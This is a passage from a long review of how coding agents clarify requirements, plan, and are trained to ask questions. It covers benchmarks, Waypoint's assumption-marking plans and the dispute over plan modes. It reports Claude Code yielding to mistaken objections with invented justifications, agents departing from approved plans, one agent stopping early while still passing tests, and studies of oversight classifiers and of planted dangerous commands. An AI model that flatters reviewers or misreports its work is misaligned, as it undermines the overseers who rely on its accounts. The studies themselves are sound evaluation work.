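| ClarifyCodeBench | 419 short programming problems | Answers questions that match a prepared list | Quality and number of questions; code tests |
| ICAE-Bench | 480 projects built from scratch | Answers up to 16 questions from stored records | Share of hidden requirements found; code tests |
| SWE-Interact | 75 tasks from existing benchmarks | Inspects the code and reveals requirements gradually | The original benchmarks' checks |
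| SWE-Together | 109 tasks from real sessions | Intervenes when the agent's work calls for it | Correctness of the result; number of corrections |
| PersonaCodeBench | 100 tasks, each paired with a user profile | Reveals personal requirements in stages | Correct code that also meets those requirements |

ICAE-Bench adds evidence that finding requirements isn't enough. GPT-5.5 found 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 found 69.6%, yet Opus passed slightly more tests, 38.2% against 37.2%. On a smaller set of 50 projects, Peng and colleagues attached every stored answer to the vague request in advance. Four of the six models still did worse than when given one coherent document. An agent may therefore benefit from rewriting its plan around the answers it receives instead of leaving them scattered through a conversation.

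Agents also forget requirements. When a model labelled the causes of failure in SWE-Interact, about a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements and about 14% were for misinterpretations and bad assumptions.

The best agent in PersonaCodeBench, published in November 2026, was GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, which produced correct code that also met the user's personal requirements in 48% of tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested whether agents failed because they learned of these requirements late. GPT-6 Luna succeeded on 19% of tasks when the user revealed the requirements in stages and 20% when the first message contained all of them. It succeeded on 45% without the personal requirements, but that gap is probably exaggerated because the researchers had used Luna to look for tasks that it solved without them and failed with them.

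This is compatible with SWE-Clar's finding that complete requirements helped a great deal. The user in PersonaCodeBench volunteers the next requirement once the agent has met the current one, whereas an agent in SWE-Clar can end the conversation without learning about some requirements.

### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

A simulated user can know and say more than a real one. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user could tell the agent which files to change, but a person reporting a bug often doesn't know that. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user may also have been more cooperative than a real one. Raghavendra and colleagues cite warnings from other studies that simulated users can be too cooperative and make agents look more successful than they are.

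ICAE-Bench limits its simulated user to stored answers and never shows it the original code or the hidden tests. This stops the simulated user from inventing requirements or leaking the solution, but it still has an answer for everything the researchers removed.

Researchers can also base simulated users on real behaviour. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled theirs on the terse, demanding developers common in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. Four of the five agents succeeded less often with this user than with a neutral one who supplied requirements on request. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate, for example, fell from 29.3% to 22.7%. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses four kinds of user derived from real interactions.

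In SWE-Together, four people compared real users with simulated ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated messages sound natural, but it doesn't show that a simulated user has the same knowledge gaps as a real one, such as the person who wrote the export ticket.

Simulated users can also say too little or give wrong answers. About 12% of the failure labels in SWE-Interact were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a flaw in the benchmark. In SWE-Clar, the supervisor sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 draft replies. About 300 of those drafts were wrong, and about 58 were still wrong after revision. Without the supervisor, roughly 7% of the client's answers would have misled the agent.

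The model that plays the user can change the ranking. In SWE-Interact, GPT-5.5 scored 25.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user. When GPT-5.5 played the user, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.7%. Some of this change is probably noise, since there were 75 tasks, but either way, small differences between agents in such tests are weak evidence that one is better.

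### What people omit and what models remember

Deleting text from an issue doesn't reproduce what people naturally leave out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real issues that annotators had judged incomplete, and the real ones contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished thoughts. These details give an agent more to investigate, but they may also make the missing information harder to notice.

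A deeper difference is that researchers can only delete what the author wrote down, which is usually what seemed important. Tacit constraints are missing even from the original text. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test on naturally incomplete issues because those have no verified complete version to compare with.

SWE-Clar partly avoids this, because its hidden requirements include some that real clients left out of their first request and explained later. SWE-Together likewise uses corrections that real users made. But these records contain only what somebody eventually said or implied. If nobody mentions the partner's script until it breaks a month after the job ends, a benchmark built from the conversation won't include it.

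Another problem is that many benchmarks use public issues and exercises, so a model may have seen the complete version in training. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied missing details from its own knowledge. A model that remembers the deleted sentence has no need to ask about it, and will score badly for not asking. Fang and colleagues argue that memory would only make models look better, which makes poor results more convincing, but this is true only when the code is being scored.

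Private material is a better safeguard. The conversations behind SWE-Clar were not public, and the tasks use synthetic records instead of the clients' own. The two models tested without asking questions passed only 5% and 6% of the tasks, so they evidently couldn't remember or guess most of what they needed.

### Guesswork and spoilers

The complete description can itself be a poor standard. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (October 2026) examines what happens when benchmark designers add hints to unclear tasks. If they add too few, an agent may write working code but fail because the tests require a function name it couldn't have known, while too many hints give away part of the solution. According to the paper, OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after finding vague tasks and overly strict tests there too.

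The proposed remedy reveals a new name only if the code defines it and the tests use it, or the reverse. The hint gives the name, its location and how to call it, but doesn't explain what the code should do. On 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks, these hints raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 55.9% to 73.5%.

For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a weaker model, the rate rose from 10.3% to 29.4%. It rose further to 72.1% with added descriptions of the required behaviour, which a model had written after seeing the reference solution. The 72.1% figure is doubtful because the same kinds of information in a different layout gave only 27.9% in another experiment, and each setting had just one run per task.

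Clarification benchmarks can have the same fault. If the complete description contains parts of the solution, F is too high, and the agent appears to have asked too little even though no real user could have told it more. If the researchers delete a function name that only the tests need, the agent loses marks for not asking about something the user doesn't care about. Researchers could avoid the second problem by supplying such names in every condition, so that asking affects the score only by revealing what the user wants.

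### Assumptions that prompt no question

All of these benchmarks mainly reward an agent for obtaining information or producing the right code. They seldom test whether it reveals an assumption it never thought to question. ClarifyCodeBench can even discourage this, because an agent that asks about a real ambiguity the annotators missed is told that there is none.

Some benchmarks come closer to testing whether agents state their assumptions. In SWE-Clar, the client can correct an interpretation that the agent proposes, so the agent can learn something by stating its assumption instead of asking an open question. But the benchmark does not score this separately. Its 512 questions also name the topic, so an agent that correctly answers a question about refunds, for example, may never have raised the subject itself.

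SWE-Interact saves the agent's first plan, and a model scores how many of the user's goals it covers. On one task, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. A plan can score well by guessing correctly, even if it doesn't tell the reviewer which parts are guesses. An export plan that states its assumption about callers would score no higher than one that makes the same assumption without stating it.

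## Writing and reviewing plans that state their assumptions

A reviewer can correct a false assumption only if the plan shows it. The plan modes built into coding agents list the intended changes, but usually give little indication of which ones rest on evidence and which rest on guesses. Waypoint, a planning add-on, instructs the agent to mark the difference. Somebody still has to read the plan, though, and during 2026 developers argued publicly about whether plan modes are worth using.

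### How plan modes work

Claude Code separated planning from coding in mid-2025. By March 2026, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI also had plan modes, according to *Plan Mode才成标配，就有人宣布它「已死」* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

In Claude Code, the user turns on plan mode with a keyboard shortcut or by typing `/plan` before a request. Once the plan is ready, the user can approve it and let the agent work without routine interruptions, approve it but check each edit, or ask for changes. They can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has allowed the agent to bypass permission checks. Codex and Cursor follow the same sequence of exploring, planning and waiting for review.

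Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined an earlier version of plan mode and found little more than a prompt. The plan was an ordinary text file in one of Claude Code's own folders. When the user entered plan mode, Claude Code added an instruction to edit only that file and repeated it from time to time, but the editing tools stayed available. The prompt divided the work into four phases: understanding the request by reading code and asking questions, designing an approach, comparing the design with the request and clarifying anything still unclear, and writing the final plan.

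It isn't clear how much has changed since then. The documentation describes a real block on edits, but 机器之心 reports that in September 2026 a commenter who claimed to work on Claude Code still described plan mode as just a prompt.

The wording of the prompt matters more for hidden assumptions than the block does. The prompt told the agent to include only its recommended approach, "not all alternatives". This keeps the plan short, but a rejected alternative is often the only sign that the agent made a choice. A sample plan from Anthropic has headings for the files that change, the order of work, the risks and the proof that the change works. Under risks, it lists another service's limit of 50 requests per second. It has no heading for assumptions the agent didn't check.

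GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro split planning into several documents. As *Waypoint* describes them, the agent writes a specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and the developer reviews each one before the agent writes the next. The developer can correct a misunderstood requirement before the agent designs anything around it, but has more to read.

### What Claude Code now does by default

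Anthropic's lesson for users recommends starting in plan mode, but new Claude Code sessions don't. Until recently they started in Manual mode, in which the agent asks before most edits and commands. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for most paid individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Organisations can turn it off, and sessions launched by a script still start in Manual mode. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, stresses that plan mode is still available, though no longer the usual first step.

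In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow malicious instructions in something the agent has read. Changing `export.py` to reply with a job number is part of what the user asked for, so the classifier would have no grounds to block it.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although it still asks them if the user's prompt explicitly depends on them. This makes an assumption more likely to reach the code before anyone has seen it, unless the user chooses to plan first.

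### What practitioners said about reviewing plans

*Waypoint*, published in November 2026, started with interviews of 10 software practitioners, nine of whom worked at large companies. They planned more carefully when a task was large, unfamiliar or sensitive, and often let the agent make small changes without a plan.

Several interviewees had seen plans fail because of something outside the repository. In one case, the agent proposed a dependency that was impossible because of a tacit network constraint, which was buried in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said that some tacit constraints existed only "in someone's head".

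Six of the ten people skimmed plans, limited their time on them, or accepted them with little review. One would read at most a page before accepting, and later found that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the code afterwards. One of these five spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line, which is a reasonable way to find bugs but late to discover a wrong assumption.

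Giving feedback on plans was also awkward. One plan contained several numbered lists that each restarted at 1, so the developer couldn't easily tell the agent which item to change. Another interviewee had started writing comments into the plan file and telling the agent to check them.

### How Waypoint marks assumptions

Waypoint consists of a viewer inside VS Code and written instructions for the agent. It doesn't modify the agent itself. The work goes through five steps.

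1. The agent explores the repository, asks the developer about choices that the repository can't settle, and writes the plan as a file in the repository.
2. It rereads the finished plan to find premises that it used but did not state.
3. It rereads the plan again from the reviewer's position and moves details that only the implementing agent needs into collapsible blocks.
4. The developer comments on any part of the plan, edits it, rejects assumptions or decisions, or changes the acceptance criteria. The agent then writes a new version, and Waypoint keeps the old one.
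5. Once the developer accepts the plan, the agent implements it and attaches evidence to each criterion it has checked.

Near the start of the plan is a research boundary, which lists the code, documents and systems that the agent inspected and the ones it could not reach. The agent then gives each important assumption one of four statuses:

- **Observed:** the agent found evidence in the repository and names the file and the part of it.
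- **Claimed:** the assumption comes from a named outside source.
- **To be tested:** a check during implementation will settle it.
- **Asserted:** the agent has no support for it.

If the repository doesn't support an assumption, the agent must either link the assumption to a check or state what would happen if it were false. AssumptionMiner also lists alternatives to each assumption, but its links lead to lines of finished code instead of planned checks.

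For important decisions, the plan gives the reason and the alternatives the agent rejected. The agent can flag a decision that departs from the request or the existing code, or one that affects a public interface or security. Each phase of the plan ends with a gate, which is a set of yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria name a command or test that the agent can run. Others need human judgement, and the agent isn't allowed to mark those as complete.

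### The export plan rewritten

Here is a shortened version of the invented export plan in this form. It starts with the agent's goal and where the agent looked.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Customers with large exports receive their files |
| Out of scope | Faster database queries; changes to the file's format |
| Inspected | The repository and its tests; the storage provider's documentation |
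| Not inspected | Web server logs; company policies; outside programs that request exports |

The assumptions come next.

| | Assumption | Status | Support, or consequence if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The worker can email a link to a customer | Observed | The email function in `worker.py` |
| A2 | The storage service keeps each file for seven days | Claimed | The storage provider's documentation |
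| A3 | The database query causes the timeout | To be tested | The first gate times each step on a large export |
| A4 | Every caller can collect the file later | Asserted | A program that reads the file from the reply will get a job number and fail |
| A5 | The migration may run in working hours | Asserted | The release will have to move to another time |

Each edit has a reason for change and a list of the assumptions it depends on.

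| File | Reason for change | Edit | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `export.py` | It builds the file while the connection is open, and the server cuts connections after thirty seconds | Record a job and reply with its number | A3, A4 |
| `models.py` | No table stores a job's status or the link to its file | Add a table through a migration | A3, A5 |
| `worker.py` | No background task builds exports | Add a task that builds the file and emails the link | A1, A2, A3 |

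The plan flags one decision, to have the server reply immediately to every export request, because it changes a public interface. The agent decided against keeping the old address as it is and giving the website a new one, because the company would then have to maintain both. The last gate requires a person who deals with partners to confirm that none of the partners' programs reads the file from the reply.

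The plan doesn't mention the partner's script, because the agent still doesn't know about it. But the colleague who does know could recognise the problem in A4, the flagged decision or the last gate. The "depends on" column, an addition to Waypoint's format, shows that rejecting A4 affects `export.py`, and the plan already describes an alternative that would keep the script working. The agent had to imagine A4 being false, which is also how obstacle analysis begins, so it described the consequence in terms of a program reading the reply.

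The same model writes the plan and rereads it for unstated assumptions, so the agent can still miss a choice that it doesn't recognise as one, such as where the worker runs.

Waypoint also treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it. This spares people a long series of confirmations, which one interviewee had learned to answer with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". But the record then looks the same whether the developer agreed with A4 or never read it. If the ticket's author is the only reviewer, the assumption will probably pass. The human gate would at least still be open when the code is finished, so the company would have another chance to ask before the release.

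### A study with 16 developers

To compare Waypoint with ordinary plan modes, the researchers asked 16 developers to plan two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand. Each participant planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with their agent's own plan mode, and the researchers varied the order. Half used Claude Code and half used Codex. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help.

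| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests about required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Participants' commitments that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average number of test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Average cost of implementation | $3.29 | $4.15 |

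Waypoint users asked for more changes to what the software should do, but they also spent more than twice as long on review. Across all sessions, there was about one request about behaviour for every 19 minutes of review and revision in both conditions. These times include waiting for the agent to revise the plan, so they are only a rough guide to effort. Waypoint seems to have increased requests about behaviour mainly by getting people to spend longer on the plan. Requests for tests and evidence rose faster than review time, from one every 22 minutes to one every 14.

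The researchers counted a participant's request as a commitment if it entered the accepted plan and they could check it in the finished work. For example, one participant wanted the trash folder to show how many days remained before each bookmark disappeared, and the agent built this. Agents followed 94% of the commitments in Waypoint plans and 61% of those in the other plans.

Much of that large difference concerns checking. Six of the seven commitments that agents ignored in ordinary plans were for tests, a final verification or delivery in small steps, and Waypoint's instructions specifically require the agent to check each criterion and record the evidence. The two sets of commitments also came from different requests, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

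Every implementation passed all the tests of what the tickets required. So did 16 other implementations that agents wrote without a plan. The tests evidently couldn't distinguish better work from worse. They didn't cover the user interface, and one implementation passed even though the agent had stopped after the server code, without making the planned web and mobile changes, and had failed a check for type errors.

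Participants felt more in control with Waypoint than in the other condition (4.13 against 3.25 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unchanged (3.88 against 3.38). They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 against 3.13), though this result was only moderately strong (p = 0.031) and the researchers tested many ratings separately. Scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the study shows people becoming more willing to authorise a plan without clear evidence that they understood it better. However, with three questions per plan and 16 participants, the quiz could easily have missed a modest improvement.

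The researchers did not plant false assumptions in the plans, so the study doesn't measure how many a reviewer catches. Participants could reject an assumption or decision directly, but the paper's breakdown of their 67 interventions lists no rejections. It lists 56 comments, some of which may have challenged an assumption.

The participants were also unfamiliar with the project. None of them was like the colleague who knows about the partner's script, so a well-marked assumption couldn't have reminded them of an unstated constraint. A test of Waypoint's main promise would need reviewers who know something the agent doesn't. The researchers suggest studying plans with several reviewers and sending particular decisions to specialists. For the export plan, this would mean sending A4 to somebody who works with partners.

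### Approval without understanding

Deployment figures are weak evidence of how carefully people read plans. HULA, a coding system, requires engineers to approve a plan of the files it will change before it writes code. *Waypoint* cites a study of HULA's deployment in which engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents.

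Neither figure shows how many bad plans engineers approved. If one plan in five contains a serious mismatch, engineers could reach an approval rate of 82% by approving every sound plan and rejecting 90% of the bad ones. They could also reach it by approving 82% of both kinds, in which case their review would not distinguish sound plans from bad ones.

To measure how many errors people catch, researchers have to plant some. Anthropic did this with permission prompts, in which the agent asks to run a single command. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the command in one ordinary prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

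The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was using the result to support a change to its product. Users also give plans more attention than commands, rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Still, the fall over the course of a session is a good reason not to ask users to confirm a long series of assumptions.

Reviewing a plausible plan before execution can also make people more likely to rely on an agent when they shouldn't, according to an experiment on agents as everyday assistants cited in *Waypoint*. Another study it cites found that the plans people prefer aren't reliably the ones that help them complete a task. Neither study was about code, but the original export plan would probably have the same effect.

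The form of the supporting evidence seems to matter. According to other research cited there, explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is correct, whereas sources can help them judge when to rely on it. This supports Waypoint's decision to attach to each assumption a file or named document that the reviewer can open, instead of a paragraph of reasoning. An assumption with the status "asserted" has no source, so the reviewer should spend more time on it.

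Some developers use the plan to save effort later. One of Waypoint's interviewees barely reviewed the finished code because the plan had already covered it. This works only if the agent does what the plan describes.

### Whether agents follow their plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that researchers often use for experiments, with four different models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The plan was a standard procedure for fixing any bug, and the agent received it as part of its instructions. It had four phases:

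1. Find the relevant code.
2. Write a test that reproduces the bug.
3. Change the code.
4. Run that test and write others to check the fix.

The researchers scored each run in three ways. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out. Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own. The overall score is

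compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

If an agent finds the code, changes it and stops, its coverage is 0.5, its order is 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance score is 0.63. The score is the cube root of the product of these three measures, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another.

The four models behaved differently. Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding, followed the planned phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases but often left out planned ones or changed their order. Compliance was generally higher on the issues that agents resolved, although this may partly be because the plan is easier to follow on easy issues.

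Changing the plan gives better evidence about its effects. Agents resolved fewer issues without the standard plan. Removing a single phase also hurt performance, even if the agent usually ignored that phase. Liu and colleagues report that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. Some sensible additions, such as running the project's existing tests at the start, also made results worse when they didn't fit how the model normally worked. Repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced violations and improved performance.

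Unlike the plans a developer reviews, the plans in this study named no files and contained no beliefs about the repository, so the poor ones had missing, added or rearranged steps instead of false assumptions. The compliance score also can't show whether an agent edited the files that a reviewer approved, and the models are well behind current ones. But the study shows that a plan can mislead an agent, and that agents depart from their plans often enough that a reviewer needs some evidence of what they did.

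The experiment with reminders suggests a simple use for a list of assumptions. In a long task, the software could show the agent the approved list again before the agent edits a file that depends on one of the assumptions. In the export plan, the agent would see the assumption about working hours again just before it ran the migration.

### The dispute over plan modes

*Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026), an essay against plan modes, drew almost 500 comments on Hacker News in September 2026. In it, Nadeem describes building and launching Nuanced, a coding application based entirely on planning. Users discussed what they wanted to build, the software pointed out ambiguities and decisions, and the discussion produced a lasting plan before any coding began. Early users showed little interest in the plan.

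Nadeem argues that plan modes served two purposes: giving the agent precise instructions and helping people understand what they were building. Better models have made the first purpose largely obsolete, because they can explore a repository and make reasonable assumptions without help. People don't need to review decisions that a model can reliably make. She thinks the second purpose matters more than ever, but that a long generated document serves it badly because "no one wants to read AI-generated text". Nuanced added a guided tour of each plan's important parts, but this only gave users more to read.

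Her other main objection is that people don't finish thinking before they start building. A first attempt teaches them something, so they change their minds and try again. Approving everything in advance made sense when mistakes took a long time to fix. Now that an agent can write the code in minutes and test it, she favours a loop of acting, checking the result, clarifying and adjusting, according to 机器之心's translation of her essay. Someone supervising hundreds of agents also couldn't read every plan, so the agents would have to find the few places where human attention is most useful.

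Kellogg (2026), in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, had also argued in March that planning leads developers into needless complexity. Jeff (2026), in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*, gave up plan mode because models now plan without being told to. The commenter who claimed to work on Claude Code also used plan mode less and less, but for complex changes to core systems sometimes had Claude produce explanatory documents, diagrams or an interactive demonstration to accompany the finished code. The Waypoint study is also consistent with this view, since its no-plan implementations passed every test that the planned ones did.

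The best answer to Nadeem's case is Leth (2026), *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, published three weeks before hers. Leth observes that a plan presents deliberate choices and arbitrary defaults "in the same tone of voice". While Leth was building an app, Claude Code proposed storing the user's list of categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen if the user had two devices. Settings didn't sync between devices, so the categories had to move into the main data model, which required other changes, including a new way to handle deletion. The proposal was reasonable and would have worked on one device. A better model might have asked about the second device itself, but the plan didn't mark the storage location as a choice.

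A second example shows that acting and testing can fail to expose such defaults. In *The model won't question your premise* (2026), Leth describes an app that tries to identify which food is causing a person's symptoms. Over six rounds, Leth adjusted the app and measured its results on invented food diaries, in which a known food made an imaginary person ill. In every round, that food caused symptoms about half the times the person ate it, often enough that most people would notice the connection without an app. The model had picked that figure, and nobody had questioned it. When Leth tried a milder, more realistic effect, the app was almost useless.

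Each round had followed the loop Nadeem recommends, but the test itself contained the false assumption, so more testing only made the wrong result look more reliable. Leth found it useful to ask what would have to be true for an approach to be right, a question that works before or during coding.

Claude Code also often gave in when Leth objected to something it had got right, and then explained why the new position was better. In any system that lets a reviewer reject an assumption, a mistaken reviewer may therefore lead the agent to replace a true assumption with a false one and produce a convincing reason for it. Leth's rule is that the agent may change its position only if it can say what changed its mind. A plan could apply the same rule by recording the new fact beside each rejected assumption.

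Many developers keep such rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, which is another way to make a tacit constraint visible. Opinions differ on how well this works. Leth had a rule against duplicating code, but Claude Code still wrote the same small service 20 times. Jeff recommends not using instruction files at all, because agents stop following them as the files grow and imitate the surrounding code instead. In controlled trials by Zhu and colleagues, however, agents almost always followed a written rule even when the existing code did otherwise. Those trials tested one clear rule in a small application, so both observations could be correct. In any case, a rule about migrations would help only if somebody had thought to write it down.

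Another commenter cited by 机器之心 defends plan mode for large repositories. A plan lets developers examine the agent's design while they can still change it. The commenter expects developers without a plan to lose track of how their software works, until code review becomes a formality. Aleinikov also recommends plan mode for large reorganisations of code and for unfamiliar projects.

The strength of each side's case depends on where the missing fact is. Nadeem is right about facts an agent can check for itself, such as the cause of the export timeout, and wrong assumptions about such facts will become a smaller problem as models improve. But the loop she favours could end successfully and still leave the partner's script broken, because the failure would appear only on the partner's side.

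Nadeem's experience is a strong reason not to rely on a long document to reach the colleague who knows about the script. A short message to say that every export request will now return a job number, and that any program expecting a file will break, would help more than a complete plan that nobody opens. The agent could send it from any mode, as long as it did so before changing the code.

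## Training agents to ask useful questions

Reinforcement learning for coding usually rewards an agent when its code passes the tests. If the training requests are complete, asking the user can't improve the result, so training doesn't encourage the agent to ask. If a request leaves out a needed fact, the user's answer can help, but the reward arrives many actions later and is the same whether the user replied in five seconds or spent an hour reading code. And if the tests don't cover the missing fact, as with the partner's script, an agent that guesses gets the same reward as one that asks.

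*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) measures how training only on task success affects an agent's questions. The agent, an open model with 36 billion parameters, was trained to find the functions that a GitHub issue requires changing. It saw only a vague version of each issue but could question a simulated user. Training on task success alone raised its F1 score from 38.59 to 56.77 out of 100, but its proactivity score, roughly the percentage of sessions that demanded little of the user, fell from 43.70 to 42.45.

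When the researchers also rewarded the model for asking easy questions and respecting users' preferences, it became much less trouble to work with, and its proactivity score rose to 75.55. Its F1 score on this task was 56.26, almost the same as with success-only training.

### Copying examples of questions

An early alternative was supervised fine-tuning. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini to make 10,000 programming problems ambiguous, incomplete or self-contradictory, and to write questions that would clear up each one. It then fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the resulting 29,896 examples.

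On exercises with deliberate gaps and contradictions, the model asked a question 57.42% of the time, up from 24.12%. It asked a question that a model judge rated good 47.68% of the time, up from 21.29%. But its success rate after receiving answers fell from 41.95% to 35.3%. A second version asked more often, and its success rate was lower still, at 29.38%. Both versions solved complete exercises about as well as before. The training examples end with the question, so the model never practised using a reply, which may explain the drop.

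Later researchers mostly use imitation as a first step and follow it with reinforcement learning, often with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same request, and each attempt receives a reward R. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

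### Which missing details matter

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) applied this to coding with CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. It reads an incomplete issue and asks all its questions at once. A simulated user answers them from the complete issue, and a separate coding agent then works on the issue. Because the coding agent is separate, a change in the success rate reflects the questions and not CLARITI's coding ability.

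To decide what the model should ask about, the researchers studied 112 issues that expert annotators had rated as badly incomplete and sorted the missing information into six categories.

| Category | Example of what is missing | Share of issues | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 65% | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 37% | 0.184 |
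| Version or environment | The version of a library | 3% | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12% | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 33% | 0.105 |
| External references | The contents of a linked page | 15% | 0.065 |

The shares here come from the paper's table. The paper's text swaps two of them, giving 65% for expected behaviour and 33% for error information. The discrepancy affects the researchers' argument that what people most often leave out isn't what agents most need. If the table is right, error information is both the most often left out and the most needed.

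The weights come from an experiment in which the researchers removed one to three categories from issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave 700 of the shortened versions to a coding agent that couldn't ask questions. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete issues. The researchers then fitted statistical models that predicted success from the categories present, and calculated a Shapley value for each category. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when it is added, across every order in which the categories could be added.

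The confidence intervals for these weights overlap, so the researchers treat the ranking as indicative only. They report that their statistical models were right more than 80% of the time, against 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76.3% of the shortened issues, so always predicting failure would have been right about 76% of the time on those issues alone.

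### CLARITI's four-stage reward

The natural reward would be whether the coding agent succeeds after getting the answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rejected this because every attempt would require a full coding run of up to 30 steps, and the result wouldn't show which question had helped. Instead, a model judge with access to the complete issue scores each set of questions in four stages:

1. **Non-redundancy** = 1 − redundant questions / all questions. A question is redundant if the incomplete issue already answers it.
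2. **Diversity** = 1 − similar questions / all questions. The judge compares the questions with each other and with recent questions about other issues.
3. **Answerability** = answerable questions / all questions. A question counts as answerable if the complete issue contains the answer.
4. **Relevance** = the average weight of the questions' categories, from the table above.

The final reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 in either of the first two stages gets zero for every later stage.

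The order of the stages prevents some easy tricks. Suppose an issue says that a build fails with exit code 1. The model could ask for the exit code, and the question would score well on answerability because the complete issue contains the answer, but that answer would add nothing new. The first stage removes such questions. The second stage discourages stock questions, such as a request for version numbers, that the model could attach to any issue.

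Suppose the model asks three questions about the export ticket, one each on the error message, the software version and the steps to reproduce the failure. If all three are new, different and answerable, their average relevance is (0.340 + 0.163 + 0.143) / 3 = 0.215, and the reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.215) / 4 = 0.804. If it asks only about the error message, the reward is 0.835. Every stage averages over the questions, so a second useful question can lower the reward.

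### What CLARITI achieved

The model first learned from 3,000 examples and then trained with GRPO on another 1,000 issues. In the test, it asked questions about 250 shortened issues from different repositories.

| Who asked | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
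| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| Nobody, but with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two did equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. By the formula from the section on benchmarks, its questions recovered 75% of the performance lost to the missing information. Error information was the subject of 26.4% of CLARITI's questions and 10.2% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 is an older model and had no special training for this task.

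In one case, an issue described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, a question that few people who report a stray space could answer: whether the spaces were explicit characters or "glue", the stretchable space that the typesetting program inserts internally.

Unanswerable questions take up the user's time and give the coding agent extra text with no usable information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this text distracts the agent, and that this is why removing the answerability stage cut the success rate to 24.4%. In their earlier tests, success levelled off as models asked more questions and a smaller share of them were answerable, which fits this explanation.

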